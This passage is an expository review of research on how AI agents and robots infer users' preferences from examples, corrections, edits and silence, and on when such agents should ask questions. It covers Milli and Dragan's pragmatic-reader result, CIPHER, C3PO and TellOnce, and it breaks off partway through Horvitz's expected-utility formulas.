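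In their example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then hands over to a robot, which can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. If she were working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that interprets this choice literally learns only that θ is below 0.5. It acts on the average of the remaining values, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot concludes that she values the two equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

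Making one of each is worth 51 to her, and making two staples is worth 92(1 − θ). So with this robot she should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. If she ignored the robot, she would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5. A robot that knows she is teaching it should therefore take "one of each" to mean that she values the two roughly equally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a simulated robot learning to navigate a grid learned better from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert demonstrations, in tests with 500 randomly chosen reward functions.

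*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) built a pragmatic reader into this game. But the best strategies for the game assume that the players can coordinate perfectly before it starts, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede is infeasible in reality. A user and her agent usually haven't agreed on anything beforehand, so the agent has to guess whether she is teaching.

### Grass and pavement

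Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it does more harm to wrongly assume that a person is teaching or to wrongly assume that they are not. In their example, a robot knows that walking on the pavement is allowed and must infer whether walking on the grass is too by watching a person walk to a goal. If grass is allowed, a person who only wants to reach the goal takes it half the time, while a person who wants to teach the robot always takes it. If grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement.

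The robot starts with even odds that grass is forbidden, then sees the person keep to the pavement. A literal reader expects this with probability 1 if grass is forbidden and 1/2 if it is allowed, so it becomes two-thirds sure that grass is forbidden (1 ÷ 1.5). A pragmatic reader expects it with probability 1 if grass is forbidden and 0 if it is allowed, so it becomes certain that grass is forbidden.

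If the person was teaching, the pragmatic reader is right and the literal reader is needlessly unsure. If she wasn't, grass is allowed in a third of the cases where someone keeps to the pavement, and the pragmatic reader is certain and wrong in all of them. Both readers' best guess is that grass is forbidden, but the literal reader's doubt gives it a reason to ask, and it will change its mind if it later sees her cut across the lawn. The pragmatic reader has no reason to ask and wouldn't change its mind even then, because it gives zero probability to grass being allowed, and Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero.

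Milli and Dragan then prove something that holds for any task in which the human and the robot share a payoff. Let H₀ be a literal human and R₀ a literal reader, which does as well as any reader could with H₀. Let H₁ be a human who teaches, and who does at least as well as H₀ when R₀ is the reader. Let R₁ be a pragmatic reader, which does as well as any reader could with H₁. If U is the payoff that a pair achieves, then

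U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

1. R₁ is the best reader for H₁, so it does at least as well with her as R₀ does.
2. H₁ does at least as well as H₀ when R₀ is the reader, by definition.
3. R₀ is the best reader for H₀, so it does at least as well with her as R₁ does.

The second and fourth pairs are the mismatches, so a pragmatic reader with a literal human never does better than a literal reader with a teaching human. This holds even if the human teaches imperfectly, as long as each reader responds perfectly to the kind of human it expects.

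This makes the literal reader the cautious choice, because its worst case is at least as good as the pragmatic reader's. It may not be better on average. Compared with the literal reader, the pragmatic reader gains U(H₁, R₁) − U(H₁, R₀) with each user who is teaching and loses U(H₀, R₀) − U(H₀, R₁) with each user who isn't, and the proof doesn't establish which amount is larger. If they were equal, the pragmatic reader would do better on average whenever more than half of users were teaching.

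### People who try to teach

Milli and Dragan tested their result on data that Ho, Littman and colleagues had collected for *Showing versus Doing* (2016). Sixty people moved across a grid of coloured tiles to a goal worth 10 points. Each of three colours was either safe or deducted two points. Participants knew which of the eight possible sets of rules applied. One group earned money only for their own points. The researchers told the other group that someone else would watch their path and then cross a different grid, and that they would earn that person's points as well.

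The second group did behave like teachers. They visited a wider variety of safe colours and, on average, returned 1.38 times to tiles they had already crossed, compared with 0.10 times in the first group. Both groups earned about the same from their own paths. In a separate experiment, a watcher had to work out which of three goals a person was heading for. People who were trying to show their goal took the more revealing route on an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for people who were just trying to get there.

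Ho and colleagues also gave the tile paths to a standard learning algorithm that assumed people were simply doing the task. It learned the rules better from people who were trying to show them. Because the algorithm was a literal reader, this result supports the second line of the proof, that good teaching helps even a reader that doesn't assume it is being taught. People often cite the study in favour of pragmatic reading, which the algorithm didn't use.

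Milli and Dragan gave the same paths to a literal and a pragmatic reader and counted how often each one's best guess at the rules was right. As the proof predicts, the pragmatic reader did significantly worse with the first group than the literal reader did with the second, who were trying to teach. Surprisingly, the literal reader also did slightly better than the pragmatic reader with the second group. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but the pragmatic reader should have been clearly ahead.

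The pragmatic reader did better than the literal reader when Milli and Dragan replaced the participants with simulated teachers who followed the teaching model exactly. Its trouble with real teachers therefore came from the ways they differ from the model, even though earlier researchers had fitted the model to these same data. When Milli and Dragan looked at each participant separately, the teaching model described only 70.0% of them better than the literal model did. The others looked more like people who were just walking to the goal. Simulating that mixture lowered the pragmatic reader's accuracy by about ten percentage points, to 90%, and hardly affected the literal reader. At 90% the pragmatic reader would still have won, so the mixture explains only part of the result. Real teachers must also depart from the model in other ways, which Milli and Dragan could not identify, and the literal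 reader handles those departures better.

A more accurate model of people seems the obvious remedy. Milli and Dragan tried one that blended teaching with literal behaviour. It predicted the participants' moves far better, but the pragmatic reader's inferences didn't improve. They also show, with a small invented dataset, that a model can predict people *better* and infer their goals *worse*. Here is their example with seats in place of abstract symbols:

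| | Books the aisle | Keeps the assigned seat | Books the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the aisle (3 bookings) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Wants the window (6 bookings) | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Model A has the frequencies exactly right, with people in both groups keeping the assigned seat a third of the time. Model B is wrong about the people who want the window, because it has them keeping the assigned seat two-thirds of the time. Model A predicts much better, giving these nine bookings four times the probability that model B does. But if someone keeps her assigned seat, and each model is used to infer what she wants, starting from even odds, model A stays at 50%. Model B gives the window a probability of two-thirds, which is right, since two of the three people who kept their seats wanted the window.

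Model B does better here because its error cancels out the error in the even odds. Twice as many of the bookings come from people who want the window, and with the correct odds, model A would also have reached two-thirds. So an agent can't judge its model by prediction alone while its prior may be off, and an agent that has seen a user make three choices usually has a rough prior. The example doesn't show that accurate models of behaviour are bad for inference in general.

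### Users who know they are giving examples

Pragmatic reading has done much better in programming by example, the field that produced Eager. Many programs can fit a user's examples, and the software usually chooses among them using a prior, which can go wrong. One system had a prior against inserting fixed text. Given "Richard Feynman" and the desired output "Mr Feynman", it took the "r" in "Mr" from "Richard", so it turned "Stephen Wolfram" into "Ms Wolfram".

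*Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (Pu, Ellis and colleagues, 2020) instead tested software designed to take into account why someone would give these examples. In the study, 48 people tried to get two robots to reproduce ten patterns on a 7 × 7 grid by placing a few symbols. After each symbol, the robot displayed its best guess out of 17,976 possible patterns. The literal robot chose any pattern that fitted the symbols, while the pragmatic robot favoured patterns that someone trying to be informative would have described with them. People needed roughly five symbols with the pragmatic robot and eight with the literal one, a difference of 2.8, and 77% found the pragmatic robot easier to work with. Several discovered that they could mark just the corners of a pattern and the pragmatic robot would infer its size, whereas with the literal robot they had to place extra symbols to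 show where the pattern stopped.

An agent could get some of this gain without reasoning about the user. Pu and colleagues also ran a simulation with an ideal teacher, where the pragmatic robot needed 3.34 symbols and a robot with a hand-made prior favoring simple patterns needed 3.8. In *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings*, Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues (2024) later proved that when the user gives only one example, a single fixed ranking of all programs can reproduce the pragmatic reader's choices exactly.

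Vaithilingam and colleagues tested the approach on *regular expressions*, which are formulas that describe patterns in text, such as "any number of 1s and then a 0". Thirty people tried to convey such patterns to both kinds of software. Half of them could only type strings that matched. For this half, the pragmatic software found the right pattern in 57 of 60 tasks and the literal software in 29 of 60. The other half could also type strings that did *not* match, and for them the difference disappeared, with success rates of 98% and 97%. The pragmatic software can evidently infer much of what a counterexample would show. This is useful because the participants found counterexamples hard to think of, and mostly gave positive examples even when they had the choice. However, the literal software was a weak baseline. It chose at random among the patterns that fitted, because the usual rule of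 choosing the shortest would have returned "any string of 0s and 1s" every time.

These systems compare every possible program with every possible example, which is feasible only in tiny domains. *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers* (Vaduguru, Fried and Pu, 2023) avoids this by having two models play the game with each other and training on the informative examples that result. Eleven people tried to convey 340 more realistic regular expressions, using up to ten examples for each. They succeeded 66.1% of the time with the model trained this way, 43.4% with a literal model, and 58.7% with a model trained on examples that people had written for 400 expressions.

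These results don't contradict Milli and Dragan's, because the circumstances were different. The programmers typed strings only to inform the software, while the people crossing the tiles were teaching and collecting points at once, so each step had two possible explanations. The programmers also saw the software's guess after every example, so they could correct a wrong guess with another example and learn over time how the software interpreted them. The people on the tiles left a fixed recording and couldn't see how it would be interpreted.

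### Reading a request for what it reveals

Users of a booking agent mostly give it instructions, and the wording of an instruction is a choice too. Suppose a traveller says "I'd like the JetBlue flight", and that flight happens to be expensive. She mentioned the airline and not the price, which suggests that she cares about the airline. An agent that considered only the flight she chose might conclude instead that she likes expensive flights.

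Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, collected 2,568 such utterances from 813 games. In each game, one person received made-up preferences about airlines, prices and other features, and told a second person which of three flights to book. The second person earned points for choosing correctly in later rounds without help, so the first had a reason to teach. Lin and colleagues then built an agent that assumes a speaker chooses her words both to get the right flight now and to reveal her preferences for later.

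On new sets of three flights, this agent picked the right one 59.1% of the time, compared with about 33% for random guessing. An agent that learned only from which flight the speaker meant scored 52.8%, and one that treated her words purely as a description of her preferences scored 57.8%. Two versions that didn't model how speakers choose their words scored 53.6% and 52.7%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from attending to how she worded her request. These results call for some caution because Lin and colleagues tested on the 91 games with the highest scores, in which the speakers were presumably the best teachers.

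Some requests reveal a lot about a person's preferences, such as one player's statement that they "would never fly with delta and american". Others only identify a flight. "I like the cheap jetblue flight" could do either, because "jetblue" may be a preference or just a label. Lin and colleagues calculated that an agent would score 62.9% if it always used whichever of the two simpler readings worked better for each request. Knowing whether the user was teaching would thus have added nearly four points to the full model's score.

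Speakers may also want to change what a listener does without caring much what he believes. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (2021) reports simulations in which speakers with this aim used exaggerations and falsehoods that improved the listener's decisions but distorted his beliefs. A traveller who says "I can't stand window seats" may only want to make sure she gets an aisle seat today. An agent that took the remark as a description of her tastes would apply it to all her future flights.

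### What recent language models do

Language models have learned from a great deal of human conversation, so they may read pragmatically without being designed to, but the evidence is mixed. *PragReST* (2026) cites several studies in which models struggled with pragmatic inference, and reports that training a model on problems it had written itself shifted it from literal readings towards the intended ones.

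Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, found that three leading models of late 2025 readily made simple inferences of this kind. The models followed instructions for building with coloured blocks, such as to stack three blue blocks and then put "two blocks" beside them. The natural assumption is that the two are also blue. One speaker, Pragmatic Pia, left out details only when the natural assumption was correct. With her instructions, GPT 5.1 made the expected inference 98% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 92.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 88.8%.

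A second speaker, Literal Lisa, also left out details, but the natural assumption was wrong for eight of her 12 incomplete instructions. After building each structure, the models saw the one she had wanted. In one version of the task, a correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question lost 5. A builder should never question Pia, because guessing earns the full 10 points. With Lisa, guessing loses about 3 points on average and asking earns 5, so a builder that has learned her pattern should always ask. The models rated their confidence lower for Lisa's incomplete instructions, so they had detected the difference, but they didn't act on it efficiently. Some asked both speakers too many questions, and others guessed instead of asking.

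Models have more trouble with demonstrations. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), which studies agents that carry out physical tasks, found that only 52% of inferences about preferences over sequences of steps were correct. After demonstrations in which the user washed fruit before cutting it, Gemini 3.1 Pro often went straight to cutting. It was far more likely to wash the fruit if it first had a written statement of the preference. An agent that doesn't notice the washing can't consider whether the user did it to teach the agent.

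### Choosing a default

An agent can give some probability to each reading. Suppose the robot on the pavement gives probability t to the idea that the walker is teaching. If grass is allowed, she keeps to the pavement with probability (1 − t)/2, and the chance that grass is forbidden is 2/(3 − t). That is 0.67 if the robot is sure she isn't teaching, 0.80 at even odds, and 0.95 if it is 90% sure she is. Any doubt that she is teaching keeps the chance below 1, so later evidence can still correct the robot. But the agent needs some way to estimate t, and the blended model in Milli and Dragan's test shows that mixing the two readings doesn't guarantee better inferences.

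The best evidence about t is usually how the example reached the agent. Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that communicating by demonstration depends on a shared understanding that the person means to convey something beyond the act itself. Flights the traveller booked before she had an agent can't meet that condition, and neither can bookings she makes for herself without thinking about who is watching. She booked them all because she needed to travel. A literal reading is the safer default for such examples. It is also safer when the agent can't tell where its examples came from, or will act on them before she can see how it understood them.

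Pragmatic reading is the better default when a user gives the agent an example for no other purpose than to teach it, as when she opens the agent's settings and adds three sample trips. This default is safer still if the agent immediately shows her what it has inferred, so that she can correct a wrong conclusion by adding another example, such as a holiday. Milli and Dragan suggest working on making agents easier to teach instead of relying on finer assumptions about how people teach.

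A literal reader can extrapolate more than a pragmatic one. Given three work trips, it is more willing to book the aisle for a holiday, because it infers nothing from the absence of holidays among the examples. If the traveller left them out on purpose, the literal reader's estimate of 0.875 is too high, and it will book aisle seats that she tried to tell it she didn't need.

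## How far does a correction reach?

However an agent reads its examples, it will sometimes guess wrong, and the user will correct it. Unlike a demonstration, a correction pairs what the agent did with what the user wanted instead. When the traveller edits an email the agent drafted, the agent learns that something was wrong and that she minded enough to fix it. An email she writes herself doesn't show which of the things she left out would have annoyed her.

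Suppose a user is flying to head office, and the agent drafts an email to her manager: "Hi Dana! I land at 9:40 on Tuesday and will come straight to the office. Can't wait to see everyone!" She deletes the last sentence and sends the rest. She left the exclamation mark after "Hi Dana", so she probably doesn't mind exclamation marks. But her edit could still reflect any of at least four rules, only some of which would allow later emails to end with "Looking forward to it!"

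| Rule behind the edit | Next email to Dana | Email to a client | Email to a friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep emails to Dana short | Leave it out | Keep it | Keep it |
| Keep work emails to business | Leave it out | Leave it out | Keep it |
| Never claim feelings on her behalf | Leave it out | Leave it out | Leave it out |
| Don't sound cheerful this time, because she is going there to announce redundancies | Keep it | Keep it | Keep it |

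So the agent doesn't know which feature of the sentence was wrong, or whether the correction applies to this email, to one kind of email, or to all emails from now on. It can't even assume that the edited email is her ideal version. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that users may fix a response only partly. In that case the agent can conclude that she prefers the edited version to the draft, but not that it should imitate the edited version.

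### Pushing a robot's arm

Robotics researchers have an unusually explicit method for deciding what a correction should change. Robots that work near people have traditionally under-extended physical corrections, treating a push as a disturbance. The arm gives way, then returns to its planned path when the person lets go, so she has to push it again.

*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), which builds on their 2017 and 2018 papers, treats a person's push on the robot as evidence about what the person wants. The robot carries a cup of coffee to a table. It scores each possible path on features such as how close the cup stays to the table and how upright it is. Each feature has a weight that represents how much the person cares about it.

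1. It plans the path that scores best under its current weights.
2. When the person pushes the arm, the robot bends its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push. It treats the result as the path she would have preferred.
3. It totals each feature along both paths and changes the weights in proportion to the differences.
4. It plans the rest of the movement again with the new weights.

With θ for the weights, Φ for the feature totals and α for the learning rate, the third step is

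θ(new) = θ(old) + α × [Φ(preferred path) − Φ(planned path)]

A robot that learns this way extrapolates from a single push. If the person moves the arm closer to one table, the robot will also move it closer to a second table. The features determine how far the correction reaches, because a robot whose feature is "distance from any table" cannot learn a rule about one table.

The method assumes that she intended every effect of her push. Suppose she presses the arm down, which raises closeness to the table by 4 units, but the cup tips slightly and loses 1 unit of uprightness. With α at 0.1, the weight on closeness rises by 0.4 and the weight on uprightness falls by 0.1, so the robot will now do less to avoid spilling the coffee. To prevent this, Losey and colleagues tried a version that infers the one feature she most likely meant to change and updates only that weight. This protects the coffee,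 but if she wanted to change two features, she has to push again for the second.

A later push can also explain an earlier one. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) describes two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries. A person pushes one arm away from an obstacle, which brings it closer to the other arm. A robot that considers this push alone concludes that she wants to squeeze the bag, so in the paper's method, the robot interprets a series of pushes together.

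### When no explanation fits

The robot still assumes that its features include whatever the person cares about. If one is missing, it will attribute her push to one of the features it has. This is the problem of missing hypotheses again. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gave the robot a way to detect it.

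Models of noisy rationality include a number, β, for how reliably a person acts on her preferences. At zero she acts at random, and at high values she nearly always does what suits her best. Researchers usually fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues had the robot estimate it along with the weights. If her behaviour looks random under every set of weights the robot can represent, she may be acting sensibly on something its model leaves out.

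The full calculation is too slow to run during a movement, so for corrections the robot uses a shortcut. It compares her push, u, with the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, u*. Its estimate is

β = k ÷ [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

where k is the number of dimensions in which she can push and λ represents how much people dislike effort. If she pushes straight down and the cup moves closer to the table, the two pushes are nearly the same and β is high. If she pushes hard sideways and the cup happens to drop a little, β is low, because that would be a strange way to lower a cup. The robot converts β into a probability that its features explain the correction, using pushes that Bobu and colleagues had recorded from 12 people whose aims they knew. It then scales the update by that probability. A push that it can explain has the full effect, and one that fits nothing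 has almost none.

Another 12 people compared this robot with one that learned fully from every push. On tasks where they corrected something outside the robot's list, such as the cup's angle when the list included only height, the robot with the check ended up significantly closer to the movement they wanted. The two robots did not differ significantly on the other tasks.

The check can miss a wrong rule or cast doubt on a right one. When Bobu and colleagues asked people to demonstrate keeping the cup away from their bodies, some of the paths also happened to stay away from a laptop. The robot's list of features included distance from the laptop but not from people's bodies, so it confidently learned the wrong rule. In another test, people showed it how to keep the cup near the table, a feature that was on its list. They lowered the cup gradually, but the robot's formula favoured lowering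 it to table height at once, so a single demonstration left the robot unsure. It needed all 12 people's demonstrations to identify the right feature clearly.

Learning less from a puzzling correction can keep a robot from learning something false, but it doesn't fix the original problem. A robot that doesn't know about cup angles will tip the cup again. Bobu and colleagues suggest that in some settings the robot could stop and ask when no hypothesis fits, though the answer has to be useful enough to justify the interruption.

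### Learning from edits to text

Nobody can list every feature of an email in advance, but a language model can propose plain-language explanations for an edit. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduces CIPHER, a system that does this for a writing assistant.

1. When the user supplies a new document, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier documents and retrieves the preference it stored with each.
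2. A language model condenses these into one description and writes a draft to match.
3. If the user edits the draft substantially, the model proposes a preference that would explain her edits, and CIPHER stores it with the document. If she changes little or nothing, CIPHER stores the preference it has just used.

CIPHER applies each preference to whatever resembles the document it came from, so the preference doesn't need an explicit scope. This works if similar texts call for similar treatment. But an email to Dana about a birthday party may resemble emails to friends more than it resembles other emails to Dana.

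Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on 200 documents per task, with GPT-4 playing a user whose preferences depended on the type of document. For example, the simulated user wanted news articles as playful stories for children and encyclopedia articles as bullet points. CIPHER was not told the document types. Compared with an assistant that learned nothing, its best versions reduced editing by nearly a third for summaries and by 73% for emails.

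Two other assistants also learned from edits but kept one preference for all documents. Their summaries needed 20% and 35% more editing than those of the assistant that learned nothing. An assistant that has learned to write for children and then summarizes a research paper that way gives the user more to fix than one with no particular style. But on emails, the two assistants reduced editing by 14% and 21%. Applying a preference too broadly can therefore still be better than learning nothing, depending on how much the user's preferences have in common across situations.

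PREDICT, a method by Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2024), examines each inferred preference more closely. The agent attempts the task using the preferences inferred so far, compares its attempt with the user's own version, revises the preferences to explain the difference, and tries again, up to three times. It then splits compound preferences into parts, so that it can drop one part without losing the rest. A language model rates how well each of the user's other texts supports each part, from −2 (strongly contradicts) to +2 (strongly confirms). If the average over at least two texts is below 0.25, the agent discards that part.

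PREDICT scored 41 points higher than CIPHER on writing tasks, on a scale where 0 is an agent that knows no preferences and 100 is one that has the full list. The test against other texts contributed 1.6 points for summaries and 5.2 for emails. Splitting preferences made the results more consistent but had no clear effect on writing quality. An agent that saw the user's earlier texts but no stated preferences did as well as PREDICT on emails and better on summaries, and combining PREDICT with the earlier texts worked best.

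Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had the simulated user write from scratch rather than correct the agent's draft, because a draft influences what an editor writes. PREDICT therefore learns from demonstrations, which it compares with its own attempts.

The study also gave each type of document a separate user, which removed the problem of scope. With a single user, the test could discard correct preferences, because it can keep or discard a preference but cannot narrow it. Suppose PREDICT infers "no cheerful endings" from the email to Dana, which strongly confirms it, and then checks it against an email to a friend, which strongly contradicts it. The average is 0, so the agent drops the preference, although it is correct for Dana.

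### Feedback in words

Users can also say what they want changed, and they often state the scope. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) put feedback such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" into a language model's instructions, and found that the model also changed its behaviour where the feedback didn't apply.

Their remedy, C3PO, retrains the model on examples from both sides of the boundary. For the feedback that specific Python coding questions should get only code and no explanation, it works like this:

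1. GPT-4 writes *in-scope* requests, where the feedback applies, such as a request for a basic queue in Python. It also writes *near-scope* requests, which look similar but shouldn't be affected, such as whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing. C3PO adds unrelated *out-of-scope* requests from a public dataset, such as when the Haitian revolution began.
2. The model answers all of them as it normally would. For the in-scope requests, it then revises its answers to follow the feedback.
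3. Training teaches the model to prefer the revised answers for in-scope requests and to keep giving its normal answers to the others.

The training minimises the sum of three losses:

L = L_DPO(in-scope) + λ₁ L_SFT(out-of-scope) + λ₂ L_SFT(near-scope)

The first term uses direct preference optimisation, which makes the revised answer more likely relative to the original. The other two use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce a given text. The λs set how strongly training protects the model's existing behaviour.

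Stephan and colleagues used 100 pieces of feedback, half written by them and half by GPT-4. They scored each answer from −1 to 1 on how much better it followed the feedback than the original model's answer did. For requests outside the feedback's scope, they averaged the size of any change, so lower is better.

| Method | Improvement where the feedback applies | Change where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
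| Feedback in the instructions | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, but reasoning first about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Training on in-scope requests only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

C3PO greatly reduced over-extension, but the model followed the feedback somewhat less where it did apply. Reasoning about relevance also reduced over-extension, but lost far more of the feedback's benefit. These results come from Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, so they are mainly of historical interest. C3PO also relies on GPT-4 to set the scope of a correction in the first step, and that scope would be a guess if the user had only said "no emojis".

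Much of the later work stores corrections as notes instead of retraining the model. Gao and colleagues had already argued that retraining a model for each of millions of users would be expensive and might undo its safety testing. But notes introduce a second place where a correction can spread too far. *The Memory Trap* (2026) separates *write-time* overgeneralisation, where the note is broader than the evidence, from *read-time* overgeneralisation, where the agent acts outside the scope given in the note. If the agent records the traveller's edit as "dislikes cheerful endings", that is a write-time error, and the agent will leave such endings out of emails to her friends even if it follows the note exactly. If it records "deleted a cheerful ending from an email to Dana about a work trip" and still leaves them out for friends, the error is at read time.

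### Corrections that don't stick

Some systems deal with over-extension by keeping fewer notes. *MindMemOS* (2026), for instance, describes a memory system that excludes corrections relevant only to the current task. The paper also notes the opposite risk of discarding a correction that the user will then have to repeat.

That risk is large even when the agent keeps the note. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collected 142 cases in which a programmer had corrected a coding agent, for example for leaving debugging files behind again. It turned some of these into 19 new tasks with 29 points to check, and left the relevant preference out of each request. Averaged over six models, agents with no access to past corrections followed 31.6% of the preferences. With Mem0, a widely used memory system, they followed 42.5%. Even when the instructions included the full list of rules, agents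 followed only 55.0%. Some acknowledged a rule or repeated it in their plans, then broke it.

The exact percentages reflect one programmer's habits, but they suggest that finding the right scope is only part of the problem, because an agent can be given a correctly scoped rule and still not follow it.

TellOnce, the system that Zhou and colleagues built in response, turns a correction into a rule with a scope, conditions and exceptions.

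1. It looks for a possible correction in each message, and consults the recent conversation to work out what the user meant.
2. It decides whether the correction should last. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" creates no lasting rule, while "in this project, do not add new dependencies" creates one for that project. If the scope is unclear, the system doesn't activate a rule.
3. It compares the result with existing rules and may revise or replace one of them. If the user has asked for concise answers and now says "be detailed this time", the old rule stands. If she says "from now on, be more detailed", the new rule replaces it.
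4. Where possible, it prepares a test of whether the agent has followed the rule. In later tasks it runs the test on the agent's work and can block an action or ask for a revision.

Adding explicit criteria and checks to the rules substantially raised compliance on the programmer's tasks, from 54.0% when agents saw only the relevant rules as text to 70.1%.

Zhou and colleagues then ran larger tests with three simulated users, who corrected agents during practice tasks and stayed silent during new ones. This table shows how often the agents violated a preference in the new tasks. PGMem, a memory system, did best among the alternatives.

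| Tasks and model | No memory | Mem0 | PGMem | TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena (office-style work with changing files), GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 83.1% | 73.6% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 93.0% | 81.5% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 96.1% | 88.1% | 68.8% |
| MemoryArena (planning trips), GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 53.6% | 36.5% | 13.6% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 47.5% | 15.6% | 12.6% |
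| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 33.8% | 32.7% | 14.5% |

TellOnce did best throughout and had little effect on how well agents completed the tasks. However, these percentages count only failures to follow a preference that applied. They show a large reduction in under-extension, but an agent that over-extended by following every rule everywhere would lose no points for it.

Rules also become harder to apply as they accumulate. In a separate test, TellOnce selected 93.3% of the relevant rules from a library of 47, but only 80.0% from a library of 497. The share of selected rules that were relevant also fell, from 84.8% to 70.2%. A user who often corrects her agent could therefore see it miss more relevant rules and select more irrelevant ones over time.

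If a user takes back something she said, the agent has to change the stored note as well. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studied agents that carry a user's claims from one chat into later ones. With one agent, taking back a claim in conversation reduced the later failure rate only from 36.3% to 33.6%, while explicitly editing the stored notes reduced it to 30.3%.

### What can narrow the scope

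A stated reason can settle both the feature and the scope. If the traveller deletes the line and adds "Dana hates gushing", the agent learns that the problem was the tone and that the correction concerns Dana. If she adds "not with the redundancies coming up", it learns that the edit was for this occasion.

Current models can use such wording well when it is explicit. Zhou and colleagues gave TellOnce 192 instructions that varied in how long and where they should apply. It kept all 48 temporary instructions out of its lasting rules, held back on all 24 that didn't make clear when they should take effect, and accepted 113 of the 120 that should last. But a user who silently deletes a sentence provides no wording to interpret, and asking for a reason doesn't always produce a clear one, as when Turvy's user answered "In this case, yes".

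If she gives no reason for a correction, the most useful evidence is a second correction in a different situation. If she also deletes "Looking forward to it!" from an email to a client, the agent can rule out the rules that cover only Dana or only the first email. If she deletes it from an email to a friend, only the broadest of the four rules remains. Another deletion in an email to Dana would show that the first wasn't a one-off, but it wouldn't help the agent choose between the other three rules, just as more work trips didn't show what she wanted on holiday. A correction in the opposite direction is just as useful. If the agent leaves the line out of an email to a friend and she puts it back, the rule doesn't extend to that friend.

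Most of the time, though, the user says nothing. Suppose the agent gives each of the four rules a probability of 25%, then leaves the cheerful ending in an email to a client, and she sends it unchanged. Under two of the rules, she wouldn't want that ending, so her silence is evidence against them. The strength of that evidence depends on how often she corrects lines she doesn't want. If she corrects them 90% of the time, the combined probability of those two rules falls from 50% to 9%. If she corrects them only 30% of the time, because she is busy or doesn't mind enough, it falls to 41%. If she had deleted the line, it would have risen to nearly 100%.

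Repeated silence helps less than it seems, because the same cause may explain every instance. If she had an independent 30% chance of objecting to each of ten emails, ten silences would reduce the probability of those two rules to about 3%. But suppose there is an even chance that she never checks emails to clients, and that otherwise she would object 60% of the time. Her chance of objecting to any one email is still 30%, but ten silences now reduce the probability only to 33%, because the agent has mostly learned that she probably isn't checking.

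A user's silence is hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues compared their simulated users with five real researchers, and the simulated users objected to the agent's work in about 6% of the cases where the researcher had said nothing. The simulated users may have been wrong about what the researchers wanted, or the researchers may have noticed a problem and let it pass, and their silence is consistent with both.

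CIPHER nevertheless treats a draft that the user barely edits as confirmation of the preference behind it. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues object that she may accept a draft as good enough even if it satisfies only some of her preferences. A lack of edits is particularly weak evidence when the agent's rule is to leave something out. If it drops "Can't wait to see you!" from an email to her friend, she can correct this only if she notices it is missing.

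## When is a question worth its cost?

An agent that can't work out what a user wants from her examples, corrections or silence can ask her. But she delegated the task to save time, and having to answer questions about every detail would largely defeat that purpose. The agent needs a way to decide when to ask and when to rely on its best guess.

One early solution was to let the user decide how confident an agent must be before it acts without asking. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) described agents that learned to handle email and schedule meetings by watching a user do it. When a new message arrived, the email agent looked up the most similar past messages and predicted that she would do the same with this one. Its confidence was higher when several past messages were close matches and most of them had led to the same action. The agent suggested the action if its confidence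 was above a "tell-me" threshold, and went ahead if it was above a higher "do-it" threshold. The user could ask for a report of what it had done. She set both thresholds separately for each type of action, so she could require more confidence for actions that were hard to reverse.

This gives the user control, but she has to pick numbers with little basis for choosing them. The system's confidence formula only measures how similar the past cases are and how well they agree, so a confidence of 0.8 doesn't mean that the agent is right 80% of the time. Even if it did, she would still have to work out why the agent should wait for 0.8 instead of 0.6.

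### Thresholds that depend on the stakes

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) derived the thresholds from what the user stands to gain or lose. His example was LookOut, a program that worked with Microsoft Outlook. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It could then open her calendar and fill in an appointment, ask her first, or do nothing.

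Let G mean that she wants the appointment and p be the probability of G. Let A be acting, ¬A doing nothing and D asking (for "dialogue"), and let u be how good each outcome is for her. The expected utilities are

eu(A) = p × u(A, G) + (1 − p) × u(A, ¬G)

eu(¬A) = p × u(¬A, G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A, ¬G)

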